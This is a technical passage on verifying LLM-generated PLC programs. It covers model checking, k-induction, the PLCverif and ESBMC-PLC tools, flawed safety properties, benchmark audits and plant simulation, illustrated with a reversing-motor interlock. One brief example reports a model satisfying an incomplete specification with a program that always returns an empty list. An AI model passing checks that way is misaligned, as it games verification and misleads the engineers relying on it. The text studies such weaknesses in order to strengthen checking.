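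Language models can also make errors when translating a ladder program for another vendor's controller, although the task looks easier because a working original exists. Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins (2026), in *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation*, converted one Rockwell shift-register program into Siemens's format. They counted 396 of its 437 elements (90.6 percent) as correct, which left 41 for an engineer to find and fix. Branches, which decide whether conditions combine as "and" or "or", had the lowest accuracy, with 35 of 41 correct.

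Their pipeline checks each rung, one line of a ladder diagram, by having the model describe it in words and write a second Siemens version from that description. It rejects the rung if the text of the two versions differs too much. This can catch a garbled translation, but the same misreading may appear in both versions. Text similarity is also a weak test of logic, because a stop contact and its negation differ by very little text, yet swapping them reverses what the button does.

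### One motor, two directions

The following program runs a conveyor motor forwards and backwards:

```
FUNCTION_BLOCK Conveyor
VAR_INPUT
  forward_button, reverse_button, stop_button : BOOL;
END_VAR
VAR_OUTPUT
  run_forward, run_reverse : BOOL;
END_VAR
run_forward := (forward_button OR run_forward) AND NOT stop_button;
run_reverse := (reverse_button OR run_reverse) AND NOT stop_button;
END_FUNCTION_BLOCK
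```

Each assignment is the start-stop line from the first section, and the program is well formed. But if an operator presses the forward button and later the reverse button, without pressing stop in between, both outputs will be on. In a typical three-phase motor circuit, each output closes a contactor (a heavy-duty relay), and the reverse contactor swaps two of the three supply wires. Closing both contactors shorts those two wires together, which can destroy the contactors and injure anyone working at the open cabinet. Careful builders fit a mechanical link that stops both contactors from closing at once, but the program does nothing to stop both outputs from being on.

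If the outputs are renamed `pump_1` and `pump_2`, and the buttons are renamed to match, the logic is unchanged, and it is correct for two pumps that may run together. A compiler treats names as labels, so it has to accept both programs or reject both. The difference is in the wiring, as with the stop button in the first section.

Adding `AND NOT reverse_button` to the first assignment and `AND NOT forward_button` to the second makes each button cancel the other direction. If both outputs start off, they can then never be on together, but both contactors may still be closed for a moment. When the operator presses reverse while the motor runs forwards, one output switches off and the other switches on in the same scan, and a contactor takes time to open. One of the engineers who reviewed AutoPLC's compiled programs for Yang and colleagues found a similar fault in a forward-reverse interlock,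 which relied on the state of the buttons and did not allow for the delay of the relays. The program needs a pause between the two directions, and its length depends on the contactors in the cabinet.

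## Proving properties of PLC programs

A compiler cannot catch the reversing motor's fault, but an engineer who knows the wiring can state the safe behavior as a property, such as "the forward and reverse outputs are never on together". A model checker then searches the program's possible states for a violation. If it finds one, it prints the inputs that lead to it. If it covers every state the program can reach and finds no violation, it has proved the property for input sequences of any length.

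### The scan cycle as an endless loop

Here is a variant of the reversing-motor program, with `f`, `r` and `stop` for the buttons and `Fwd` and `Rev` for the outputs:

```
Fwd := (f OR Fwd) AND NOT stop AND NOT Rev;
Rev := (r OR Rev) AND NOT stop;
```

The first line keeps the forward output off while the motor runs in reverse. The second line has no matching condition.

A model checker cannot know which buttons an operator will press, so it allows every combination in every scan. In effect it analyses this loop:

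```
Fwd := FALSE; Rev := FALSE
repeat forever:
    f, r, stop := any values
    Fwd := (f OR Fwd) AND NOT stop AND NOT Rev
    Rev := (r OR Rev) AND NOT stop
    check NOT (Fwd AND Rev)
```

*ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) builds the same kind of loop from ladder diagrams. A property that holds for arbitrary inputs also holds for any input from the real buttons. However, a reported violation may need inputs the plant can't produce, such as a gate's "open" and "closed" sensors both being true. An engineer can exclude such inputs with an assumption, but then the proof no longer covers a broken sensor that produces them.

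The check stands at the end of the loop because a value that exists only partway through a scan never reaches the contactors.

The program's state consists of the values that survive from one scan to the next. Here, those values are `Fwd` and `Rev`, so there are four states: off, forward, reverse and both on. From each state, each of the eight button combinations leads to a next state.

Model checkers usually take properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every point from now on" and F means "at some point from now on". The motor's property is G ¬(Fwd ∧ Rev), which says that the forward and reverse outputs are never on together. The formula G (stop → F ¬Fwd) says that whenever someone presses stop, the forward output is off then or at some later point. A finite run can refute the first formula, but refuting the second takes an endless run,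 so the checker looks for a cycle of states that the program could repeat forever with the forward output on.

### One scan with both outputs on

From the off state, the four button combinations that include `stop` lead back to off. With `stop` released, pressing nothing also leads to off, `f` alone leads to forward, `r` alone leads to reverse, and `f` and `r` together lead to the state where both are on. The checker finds this violation after one scan and prints the route to it as a counterexample trace. The table also shows the next scan.

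| Scan | f | r | stop | Fwd | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressed | pressed | released | on | on |
| 2 | released | released | released | off | on |

In scan 1, the first line reads `Rev` while it is still off, so it switches `Fwd` on. The second line then switches `Rev` on without reading `Fwd`. In scan 2, the first line reads `Rev` as on and switches `Fwd` off.

Pressing `r` alone while the motor is running forwards also causes this. The first line again runs before `Rev` changes, so both outputs are on until the next scan. Every reversal from forward without a stop in between therefore goes through the forbidden state.

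A test can easily miss this fault. With a scan every 10 milliseconds, both outputs are on for 10 milliseconds, so a test that reads them every 100 milliseconds has a one-in-ten chance of catching the fault each time it occurs. After twenty reversals at unrelated moments, the test still has a 12 percent chance of missing the fault every time. SemaPLC's benchmark compares sampled outputs of this kind, although Tu and colleagues also give their agent a tool that records every scan. Such a recording would show the fault, but only if the test includes a direct reversal.

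The repair adds the missing condition to the second line:

```
Rev := (r OR Rev) AND NOT stop AND NOT Fwd;
```

The checker repeats the search on the new program.

| State before the scan | Next state if `stop` is pressed | Next state if `stop` is released |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Forward if `f` is pressed, reverse if only `r` is pressed, otherwise off |
| Forward | Off | Forward |
| Reverse | Off | Reverse |

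After one scan the program can be in any of these three states, and further scans lead to no others. The search is complete and "both on" is not among the reachable states, so the property always holds. The repair also means that the operator now has to press stop before changing direction.

### Bounded checking and k-induction

Listing every reachable state works for three states but not for billions. Bounded model checking instead copies the loop body *k* times and turns the copies into one logical formula. A solver then looks for inputs that make the check fail in at least one copy. One copy is enough to expose the motor fault. If the solver finds no such inputs for 20 copies, the check holds for the program's first 20 scans but could still fail on a later one.

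A method called k-induction can extend the result to every scan, in two steps:

1. The base case confirms by bounded checking that the first *k* scans satisfy the property.
2. The inductive step confirms that if any *k* scans in a row satisfy the property, the next one does too.

For the repaired motor, *k* = 1 is enough. Whatever state a scan starts in, even one with both outputs on, the second line switches `Rev` on only if `Fwd` is off, and nothing changes `Fwd` before the scan ends. The outputs are therefore never on together after a scan.

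Other properties need a larger *k*. Suppose two redundant channels each copy the same input into a first memory bit and, one scan later, into a second. The property to prove is that the two second bits agree. An inductive step of one scan fails because it allows a starting state in which the second bits agree but the first bits differ, and the next scan copies the differing values into the second bits. The real program never reaches that starting state. With *k* = 2 the proof succeeds, because the first of the two scans loads the same input into both first bits.

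### What the motor proof leaves out

The proof covers the PLC's outputs but not the contactors, on which the short circuit depends. Suppose the motor is running forwards, the operator is holding `r`, and a loose wire makes `stop` true for one scan. The program switches `Fwd` off in that scan and `Rev` on in the next. The outputs are never on together, but they switch only one scan apart.

The forward and reverse contactors are both closed at once if the forward one takes longer to open than one scan plus the reverse one's closing time. With a 10-millisecond scan, a 15-millisecond closing time and a 40-millisecond opening time, they are both closed for 15 milliseconds. A normal press of the stop button lasts longer than those 15 milliseconds and would hide the problem.

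A timer that keeps `Rev` off until `Fwd` has been off for, say, 100 milliseconds would prevent this. The matching property is harder to prove because it depends on elapsed time as well as the current outputs. The proof would still rely on an engineer's figure for how long the contactor takes to open, and a contactor whose contacts have welded together never opens. The program can guard against that only if it reads a feedback contact that shows the contactor's actual position.

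### PLCverif

PLCverif is an open-source tool developed at CERN for engineers who don't know temporal logic. As Darvas and colleagues describe it, the user fills in a requirement pattern, and PLCverif generates the temporal formula. It then parses the PLC code, builds a simplified model, passes the model and formula to an external model checker such as nuXmv, and presents the result in readable form. CERN uses it on critical control programs. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior note in *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) that it found safety violations in one accelerator protection system that manual review had missed.

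A report that PLCverif found no violation is incomplete unless it names the model checker PLCverif used. nuXmv can prove that a property holds for every future scan, but the default, according to *ESBMC-PLC+*, is CBMC, a bounded checker that covers only a fixed number of scans.

PLCverif reads Siemens's dialect of Structured Text, so ladder diagrams must be translated first. Darvas and colleagues found that Siemens's software could export a ladder program only after converting it to the older Instruction List language. Instruction List works directly with the processor's registers, which Structured Text cannot access. Darvas and colleagues therefore represent the registers as extra variables, so that one load instruction becomes two assignments. They also sketch a proof that this translation preserves the program's behaviour. If the translation changed that behaviour, the checker would prove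 something about a different program.

### Checking one scan with Why3

Deductive verification works backwards from a condition to what must be true beforehand. *Automated Deductive Verification for Ladder Programming* (Cousineau, Mentré and Inoue, 2019) describes a Mitsubishi Electric prototype that applies this method to ladder diagrams using Why3, a platform for program proofs. The prototype checks for run-time errors such as overflow, division by zero and instructions that receive values they can't handle.

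In their example, a closed contact makes the program add 1 to a stored number and convert the result into a four-digit code for a display. The conversion accepts only values from 0 to 9,999. The prototype works backwards from this limit to calculate that the number must lie between −1 and 9,998 before the addition. A solver searches for a starting value outside that range and finds 9,999. The prototype marks the faulty instruction on the diagram and colours the active wires, so a technician can follow the error without reading a formula.

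The engineer does not have to write a property for this check, because the limits it tests come from the PLC instructions themselves. This makes it useful as a standard independent of the language model that wrote the program, although it can't show that a motor turns the right way. On an industrial sample of 1,657 contacts, coils and instruction calls, the check took three to four seconds on a laptop.

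The prototype is fast partly because it analyses only a single scan, which it assumes may start with any values in memory. If a later rung resets the number before it reaches 9,999, the program is safe, but the prototype still raises an alarm. Cousineau and colleagues planned to reduce such false alarms by analysing several scans in a row.

### ESBMC-PLC

ESBMC-PLC, which first appeared in June 2026, adds a front end to ESBMC, an existing model checker, so that it can read ladder diagrams directly. It proves properties by k-induction. Users choose from five kinds of property and don't need to write temporal logic.

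| Kind | What the tool looks for | Example for the motor |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A scan that ends with the expression false | `NOT stop OR NOT Fwd` |
| Absence | A scan that ends with the expression true | `stop AND Rev` |
| Mutual exclusion | Two listed variables true together | `Fwd`, `Rev` |
| Reachability | Any input sequence that makes the expression true | `Fwd` |
| Response | A trigger that stays true too long without the response | Trigger `stop`, response `NOT Fwd` |

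The response property does not guarantee a response to a trigger that ends within the limit, because its counter returns to zero when the trigger ends. If the limit is two scans and someone presses a start button for exactly two scans with no effect, the program still satisfies the property.

A program that never switches anything on satisfies every mutual exclusion property, so ESBMC-PLC also runs a reachability check to confirm that each variable in the exclusion can become true. If one can't, it marks the proof as vacuous. It found two such cases among 207 properties, one of them for a second pump that the program never ran.

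This check is necessary because the tool has passed programs whose logic it had not fully read. The first version accepted ladder files in the common graphical format but extracted no logic from them, so it analysed an empty loop in which every variable stayed false. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* gives the example of a rule that a water pump may run only when the pool is low. The rule passed because the pump never ran. The repaired version followed the connections in the file from the left power rail to each coil but ignored timers on those paths. A traffic-light program therefore still produced an empty proof until the next version added support for timers.

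For the October 2026 revision, Dantas and colleagues tested ESBMC-PLC on 241 ladder programs with known answers:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Correctly proved safe | 127 |
| Violation correctly found | 90 |
| Reported safe, but the proof relied on arithmetic overflow | 7 |
| Refused because the program used unsupported features | 17 |

The median run took 0.03 seconds. To check the verdicts independently, the team also ran PLCverif with NuSMV, nuXmv's predecessor, on 207 of the programs, and the two tools gave the same verdicts on all of them.

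No verdict contradicted the answer key, but the team had corrected one answer in the key after an earlier run. The program was a textbook interlock for a reversing motor, much like the repaired example above. The key had listed it as unsafe because an earlier checker used each output's value from the previous scan. In that model, both rungs read the other direction as off, so pressing both buttons switches both outputs on, which made a convincing but false counterexample. A PLC runs the rungs in order, so the second rung reads the value the first has just written, and the program is safe.

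Dantas and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into the translation. They prove on paper that one pass of their loop matches one scan of a ladder program, under stated assumptions. They also compare their translations of individual programs with the C code that the MATIEC compiler generates from the same file, using a solver to search for any input and memory values on which the two differ after one scan. Of 413 ladder programs collected from GitHub, ESBMC-PLC accepted 115. The comparison worked for 104 of these and found no differences.

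The evaluation supports the tool's accuracy on small programs but provides little evidence about industrial ones. The team wrote 217 of the 241 test programs. The 104 programs from GitHub had a median of six contacts, coils and blocks, and the tool rejected 72 percent of the collection.

All 127 proofs also concern properties that one scan preserves from any starting state, like the motor's. ESBMC can currently prove only this kind by induction. Since a correction that removed a wrong verdict, its inductive step checks the property from the first scan of the window onwards, so a larger *k* no longer helps. On the two-channel example and a similar one with two counters, ESBMC found every planted fault but could not prove any of the correct versions, all of which PLCverif proved with NuSMV. In June, *ESBMC-PLC+* claimed strictly stronger guarantees than PLCverif, but the October tests show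 that this is untrue for properties that depend on history.

A correct verdict also has limited value if the property is wrong. *ESBMC-PLC+* reports a violation in a program that starts motor A, then after two seconds switches it off and starts motor B. One property forbids both motors from running together, and another forbids B from running while A is off. Together they forbid B, which the program is meant to start, from ever running. The paper describes the violation as a real defect that lasts for one scan, but in the printed program B stays on, as intended, until someone presses stop.

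### Agents4PLC

*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) puts a model checker into the loop that generates the code. Several language-model agents divide the work of planning, writing, debugging and validating a Structured Text program. A compiler checks each draft, and PLCverif with nuXmv model-checks the code that compiles. If either check fails, the agents receive its output and try again.

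Liu and colleagues claim to verify the code itself, whereas LLM4PLC verified the specification. In LLM4PLC, a language model wrote the input for nuXmv. If it left out a mistake in the Structured Text, nuXmv could pass a design that the code did not follow. PLCverif uses ordinary software to derive its model from the code, so the same program text goes to the checker and the compiler.

The original results were modest. With GPT-4o, Agents4PLC passed 8 of 16 easy tasks and 2 of 7 medium ones.

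Tu and colleagues later ran it with seven newer models on an enlarged set of 117 tasks, after correcting faults in the benchmark. They checked the finished programs with PLCverif and nuXmv in a separate step that the agents could not see.

| Method | Mean pass rate over seven models | Pass rate with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| Model in SemaPLC's loop, without its tools and skills | 55.3% | 71.8% |
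| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

AutoPLC repairs code using only compiler messages, yet it did almost as well as Agents4PLC, which uses feedback from a model checker. That feedback apparently helped the agents little. Agents4PLC also took about 454 seconds per task, compared with 71 for SemaPLC, which compiles and runs its drafts but does not model-check them. A model checker may therefore be more useful for blocking faulty programs than for helping a language model repair them.

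The pass rates also overstate how many programs a checkpoint should accept. Under a criterion taken from Agents4PLC, a program passes if at least 80 percent of its properties hold. The 117 tasks have 607 properties, or about five each. A program with five properties can violate one and still pass, even if it is the interlock between forward and reverse. A checkpoint would have to require every safety property to hold.

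### Timers and state explosion

Each additional variable multiplies the number of possible states, a problem known as state explosion. Timers increase the number far more than true-or-false variables do. If a timer's elapsed count can take 32,768 values, two timers have about a billion combinations and eight have about 10³⁶.

*ESBMC-PLC+* shows how timers slow nuXmv. nuXmv took 0.04 seconds to prove that a tank controller with no timers was safe. It took 86 seconds on a bottle-filling program with two timers, and after two minutes it had not finished a traffic-light program with eight timers. ESBMC needed less than 0.2 seconds for each program, because it represents a timer's value as a symbol and doesn't have to build the set of reachable states.

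Verification time depends on more than the number of timers. The June comparison used a translation into nuXmv's language that Dantas and colleagues had written. In October they used PLCverif's own translation on different programs, ten of which contained timers. The verdicts on all ten were correct, and no run took more than two seconds.

Verifiers can also prove properties involving time in milliseconds. A PLC detects that a timer has expired only when it runs a scan, so the delay depends on the scan's length. If scans last between 15 and 25 milliseconds, a 100-millisecond timer may stand at 99 milliseconds in one scan and expire in the next, 25 milliseconds later. The worst case is 124 milliseconds, which ESBMC-PLC confirmed by bounded checking. To prove such deadlines for every future scan, Dantas and colleagues had to supply additional facts, for example that the elapsed time never exceeds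 the preset. ESBMC then proved exact deadlines of up to 20 seconds for single timers in under 0.2 seconds, but it could not prove exact deadlines for two timers in a row.

In automatic pipelines without such help, the results can be much worse. Tu and colleagues counted how often PLCverif with nuXmv reached any verdict, satisfied or violated, on 1,293 programs that SemaPLC had generated:

| Programs | Number | Properties | Inconclusive |
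|---|---|---|---|
| No timers or real numbers | 916 | 4,653 | 24.3% |
| With real numbers | 345 | 1,845 | 13.0% |
| With on-delay timers | 32 | 174 | 100% |

The results for all 174 properties of the timer programs were inconclusive, mainly because the pipeline did not support some program patterns and some translations failed. These are shortcomings of one pipeline, since PLCverif handled timers correctly in the October tests, where Dantas and colleagues had prepared the programs for it. However, an engineer who relies on an automatic pipeline still doesn't learn whether the properties hold.

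This sample also has few timer programs (32 of 1,293). Even among the 104 small GitHub programs that passed ESBMC-PLC's comparison, 27 used a timer or counter. A factory's own programs would probably encounter the gap more often than the benchmark programs do.

If this pipeline counts inconclusive results as failures, as it must with timeouts, it would reject all 32 timer programs, including any that are correct. It would probably also reject the motor program after an engineer added the pause that protects its contactors, but approve the version without the pause.

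## Where the properties come from

A model checker can prove that a program has a property, but someone has to write the property first. In pipelines such as LLM4PLC, the language model that writes the program also writes the property, so a proof can succeed because both contain the same mistake, and the success gives nobody a reason to look for it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that when such a pipeline fails, it is often unclear whether the program, the property or the proof tool is at fault.

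### Four faults in a property

The start-stop motor from the first section, `motor := (start OR motor) AND NOT stop`, shows how a property can go wrong.

| Fault | Property | What the checker reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | `start → motor` | A violation when someone presses both buttons, although the program is right to stop |
| Missing | Only `stop → NOT motor` | A pass, even for a program that never runs the motor |
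| Vacuous | `fault → NOT motor`, where nothing ever sets `fault` | A pass for any program |
| Shared misreading | `stop → NOT motor`, where pressing the button makes `stop` false | A pass, although the motor runs only while someone holds the stop button |

A wrong property at least makes a correct program visibly fail the check. In an automatic repair loop, though, the language model may change the correct program to satisfy the wrong property, for example by letting the start button override the stop button.

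A useless program can satisfy a specification that omits necessary properties. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether language models can write programs together with proofs, includes an incomplete specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates. One model satisfied it with a program that always returns an empty list.

The reachability check in ESBMC-PLC finds some vacuous properties, but a more superficial check may miss them. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a gate that tests whether generated code refers to a separately named specification. A specification that is true of every program can pass this gate if it has a name.

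Shared misreadings are hardest to notice because the program and the property agree. They become more likely if the language model derives the property from the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had three models write specifications for 500 correct programs. A verifier could prove 22.7 percent of the specifications written from the code alone, and 9.3 percent of those written from the requirement and the function's signature. In one example, the specification written from code mirrored the implementation. That did no harm because the implementation was correct, but a specification that mirrors a faulty program will describe the fault as the intended behaviour.

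### The gripper that never opened

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) run generated programs against simulated plants (see the next section). They report that one program, which had passed all its property checks, shared a misreading with the properties. GPT-5.5 had written both, in the team's adaptation of Agents4PLC.

The task was to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a receiver. An input called `X22` turns on when the receiver has received the workpiece. GPT-5.5 took it to mean that the receiver was ready. In simplified form, the program contained this line:

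```
open_gripper := releasing AND X22;
```

One of the generated properties required `X22` to be true whenever the program commanded the gripper to open before the job was complete. The line above satisfies it. But the receiver cannot receive a workpiece that the gripper is still holding, so the program waited for `X22`, which could become true only after the gripper opened. Kim and colleagues ran the program under three sets of conditions, for 1,600 scans each, and the gripper stayed closed every time. The program broke no safety rule, because it is not dangerous for the gripper to keep holding a workpiece.

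The step that wrote the properties had no access to the program. This separation did not help, presumably because both steps used the same model and task description.

The model checker could not expose the mistake either. It had no model of the plant and allowed `X22` to take any value, so it included runs in which the signal turned on by itself. A reachability check would have passed for the same reason. If an engineer adds the assumption that `X22` stays off until the gripper has opened, a checker can show that `open_gripper` never becomes true. But writing that assumption requires someone who knows what the sensor detects, and a language model that has already misinterpreted the signal is a poor source for it.

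A single case cannot show how common such misreadings are, but the other verdicts from the same experiment are also discouraging. Eleven programs passed their property checks and succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated runs; all three failures came from the gripper program. Another fourteen still violated a property when the workflow ran out of attempts, yet they succeeded in 49 of 53 runs. Both rates are about 92 percent, and neither group broke a safety rule. The generated properties did not separate working programs from broken ones, although the two groups had different tasks and a property may forbid something that the simulation never tried.

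### Errors in a benchmark's answer key

Before comparing PLC generators, Tu and colleagues had PLC engineers audit the Agents4PLC benchmark, whose properties are used to check programs for 117 tasks. In three rounds, the engineers found faults in the properties for 43 of those tasks. After further review, the team had revised 53 tasks. The faults included wrong constants, contradictions, duplicates, thresholds with no basis in the requirement, and tautologies, which are true of every program.

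A property with a wrong constant can make a correct program fail, and a property that is a tautology raises every program's score because no program can violate it. The benchmark lets a program with five properties violate one, so if one of the five is a tautology, the program needs to satisfy only three of the four meaningful ones to pass.

Tu and colleagues do not say whether anyone had checked the original properties by hand, but there is other evidence that people get properties wrong. *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026) tested 30 programs against 275 rules written for them in a different benchmark. That benchmark's own reference programs violated two of these rules. One program, for instance, let a user set a high-high alarm limit below the high limit.

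Professional engineers also write incomplete requirements. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that these are the most common discrepancy that verification finds at CERN, which has verified PLC programs for years. In these cases, the program does what the engineers wanted, but the written requirement leaves something out. For example, one diagram of operating modes did not specify what should happen when requests for automatic and forced mode arrive together.

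### Patterns and structured English

PLCverif offers engineers eight sentence patterns with blanks. An engineer can specify the motor's interlock by entering `Fwd AND Rev` in the pattern "{1} is impossible at the end of the PLC cycle". The patterns cover only common requirements, and they provide no way to confirm that a complicated property means what the engineer intended.

*Automated Verification of Programmable Logic Controller Programs against Structured Natural Language Requirements* (Ádám, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2023) connects PLCverif to FRET, a NASA requirements tool. FRET accepts a restricted form of English with up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. The choices for scope, condition and timing give 160 combinations, each with its own temporal logic formula. An algorithm generates these formulas, and its developers have proved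 that the formulas have the intended meaning.

The engineer still has to choose the right sentence. Consider this one:

```
When stop the Conveyor shall satisfy !Fwd
```

It looks like a rule that the stop button stops the motor. But if a sentence gives no timing, FRET assumes "eventually", so a program that stops the motor an hour later satisfies it. "When" also triggers only at the moment `stop` becomes true. The sentence below covers every scan in which `stop` is true:

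```
Conveyor shall always satisfy if (PLC_END & stop) then !Fwd
```

`PLC_END` marks the end of a scan. FRET includes a simulator in which the engineer switches signals on and off along a timeline and sees where the requirement holds. CERN used it to check a property of a safety function for a magnet test facility, which had too many operators and brackets to check reliably by eye. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) reports that FRET can also test whether a requirement is realisable, meaning that some system could satisfy it whatever the inputs.

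FRET makes translating sentences into formulas much more reliable, but any independence in the check comes from the person who writes the sentence. An engineer who thinks `X22` means "ready" can write the faulty gripper property in valid FRET English, and the simulator will show that the formula matches what the engineer wrote. If a language model fills in the fields, the check is no more independent than before.

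An engineer can also correct the model's interpretation before any code exists. In *LLM-based Iterative Requirements Refinement in FSM with IEC 61499 Code Generation*, Vyatkin, Patil and colleagues describe a tool that turns a request into a state machine and displays it. The engineer requests corrections, tries the state machine on a simulated machine, and only then generates the code. In a diagram of the gripper task, an arrow from "holding" to "released" labelled "workpiece received" would be fairly easy to question, but only if the engineer sees the signal's real description rather than the model's paraphrase.

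### A second reader

The clearest way to make the property independent is to have someone else write it. For a system that keeps people out of radiation areas at GSI, a German accelerator laboratory, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used three teams. GSI engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and another CERN team verified it. The verifiers took any discrepancy to the GSI engineers, who worked out with the programmers which side was wrong. This makes the property independent of the programmers, but both CERN teams relied on the same requirements, so an error in those could still reach the program and the proof. It also takes three teams of engineers, which few factories will pay for each time a language model edits a program.

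A second language model would be much cheaper. If each of two models misreads a given signal 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both misread it 1 percent of the time. If the same ambiguous sentence misleads both, the figure can be as high as 10 percent. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for both jobs, so their case does not show how much a different model would help. Different models probably do catch each other's random errors, but they all read the same task description, and none of them can inspect the sensor. Until someone measures how often their errors coincide, a plant should treat agreement between two models as weak evidence. Disagreement is more useful if the plant sends it to an engineer instead of back into the repair loop.

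### A safety list for the whole plant

A plant can also keep a list of rules that apply to every request, such as the motor's interlock. Engineers write the list before the request arrives, so the language model's misreading of the request cannot affect it.

SemaPLC has a similar checklist, written by its developers, that covers mutually exclusive commands, dangerous actuator states during an alarm, control based on a faulty sensor, and ways to bypass an interlock. But the agent that wrote the program also judges whether it meets each item, so only the checklist is independent of the agent. To make the judgments independent too, an engineer has to connect each item to the plant's actual signals and test the program against it with a model checker.

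Even then, the list covers only known hazards. It would have passed the gripper program, which was useless but safe.

### Seeding faults

Fault seeding tests the properties themselves. The tester makes small changes to a program and counts how many of the altered versions (mutants) violate at least one property. The table shows three mutants of the start-stop motor and three properties. "`motor` before" is the value of `motor` from the previous scan.

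| Mutant | `stop → NOT motor` | `start AND NOT stop → motor` | `motor` before `AND NOT stop → motor` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `motor := start OR motor` | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `motor := FALSE` | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| `motor := start AND NOT stop` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

An engineer who had written only the first property would find two mutants still passing and know that something was missing.

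Properties written by language models often do badly on such tests. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list's length is at least zero, which no faulty program can violate. *Spec-Harness* (2026) used 33 mutants to test a specification that a language model had written for a short Java method. The specification passed the verifier but scored only 0.36, compared with 0.94 for an exact one. An empty specification also passed, and it scored 0.09 rather than zero only because the verifier could not prove an unrelated range check in some of the mutants.

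So fault seeding is good at exposing missing and vacuous properties. But it isn't an independent test of the other properties, because it assumes that the original program is correct. If a tester deletes `AND X22` from the gripper program, the new version violates the faulty property. This counts as a detected fault, even though the deletion fixes the program.

To catch a shared misreading, the tester also needs programs that are known to work. When Kim and colleagues tested their own evaluator, it detected the intended fault in all 542 programs they had designed to break a rule, and it accepted 72 alternative solutions to the tasks. One working gripper program would have shown that the property about `X22` was wrong, because the property would have rejected it. But that program has to come from a source other than the generator.

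### Recordings of a working machine

If the machine already exists, a new program can be checked against its recorded behaviour. Chang and Khan used recordings to recover PLC programs whose source code is no longer available. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, wrote each program from a summary of the recorded inputs and outputs. Ordinary software then replayed the recorded inputs through the new program and compared its outputs with the recorded ones, scan by scan. The comparison doesn't use an English request, so a misinterpretation of one cannot affect both the program and the check.

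Of 47 recovered programs, 43 reproduced their recording exactly. On new random inputs, the programs agreed with the originals on an average of 94 percent of scans. On inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault, agreement fell to 83 percent, and for one pulse generator it fell from 100 to 13 percent. Most of the errors were in parts of the program that the recording had never exercised. For 31 of the imperfect programs, Chang and Khan started again with an extra recording that covered rare behaviour. Agreement on further inputs of this kind rose from 80 to 98 percent.

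An exact match with a recording is good evidence for the situations in that recording and weak evidence for any others. Normal production rarely includes the emergencies that matter most for safety. Plant archives also typically store one sample per second, while Chang and Khan recorded every 100-millisecond scan in their main tests. Such an archive would almost always miss the reversing motor's 10-millisecond fault.

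A recording also preserves the old program's mistakes. To check that Claude was not recalling the original code, Chang and Khan replaced ten programs with published mutants, each with one deliberate change in behaviour, and recorded those instead. The recovered programs agreed with the altered versions on 98 percent of scans and with the originals on 41 percent. If one of those changes had been a bug, a recovered program that reproduced it would still have passed the replay.

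Recordings are most useful when the new program should behave like the old one, for example when a language model translates a ladder program for another vendor's controller. They can't be used to check a newly requested function, because no machine has performed it yet.

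## Running PLC programs against a simulated plant

Replaying a recording can't show how the plant would respond to a new program, because the recorded inputs are fixed. For example, if the old program opened a valve to fill a tank and the new one opens it two seconds later, the replayed level sensor still rises at the old time. The comparison flags the late valve, but it can't show whether the tank would have run dry. A simulated plant can, because its sensor readings depend on what the new program does.

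### Emulation, replay and closed-loop simulation

An emulator runs a PLC program scan by scan on an ordinary computer. The three common ways to test a program with an emulator differ in where the inputs come from.

| Test | Source of the inputs | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation with forced inputs | A tester or a script | The outputs are right for those inputs |
| Replay | A recording of a working machine | The program responds like the old one |
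| Closed-loop simulation | A simulated plant that reacts to the outputs | The program gets the simulated job done |

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a real controller takes the emulator's place and drives the simulated plant. This also tests the controller's own timing and dialect.

An emulator runs a program's timers, so it can test the timer programs on which SemaPLC's formal pipeline reached no verdict. But Chang and Khan's emulator gave different outputs from code compiled by MATIEC on nine of 144 combinations of program and inputs, because MATIEC converts a time into a number of seconds and the emulator converted it into milliseconds. The standard leaves this choice to the vendor. A program that converts an elapsed time and compares it with 5 could therefore wait five seconds on one controller and five milliseconds on another.

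The result also depends on how often the tester checks the outputs. Chen and colleagues, who forced the inputs instead of simulating a plant, found 157 faulty programs by comparing outputs with a reference after every scan. Checking only every fifth scan missed 34 of them, and checking only the last scan missed 98. The faulty shift register described earlier, for instance, gave wrong outputs for two scans before a reset hid the error.

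### A lift that rises too early

PLCWorld, the benchmark that exposed the gripper program in the previous section, connects an emulated PLC to a simulated plant. Kim and colleagues define each cycle with three equations:

```
(C[t+1], Y[t]) = Exec(C[t], X[t]; Δt)
P[t+1]         = F(P[t], Y[t], θ[t], Δt)
X[t+1]         = H(P[t+1], θ[t+1])
```

In the first equation, the program reads the sensor inputs X and its own memory C, then produces the outputs Y and an updated memory. In the second, the plant's state P advances by one scan interval, Δt, under those outputs. In the third, the plant's new state determines the sensor readings for the next scan. The symbol θ stands for conditions outside the program's control, such as how quickly a gripper closes or when someone presses start.

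Kim and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```
close_gripper := start;
wait(IN := close_gripper, PT := T#150ms);
raise_lift := wait.Q;
```

In one PLCWorld task, the gripper takes between 100 and 200 milliseconds to close and hold the part, so the program above works in some runs and fails in others.

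| Time after the command | Gripper that needs 120 ms | Gripper that needs 200 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 120 ms | Holds the part | Still closing |
| 150 ms | Lift rises with the part | Lift rises without the part |
| 200 ms | Part on its way up | Gripper closes on nothing |

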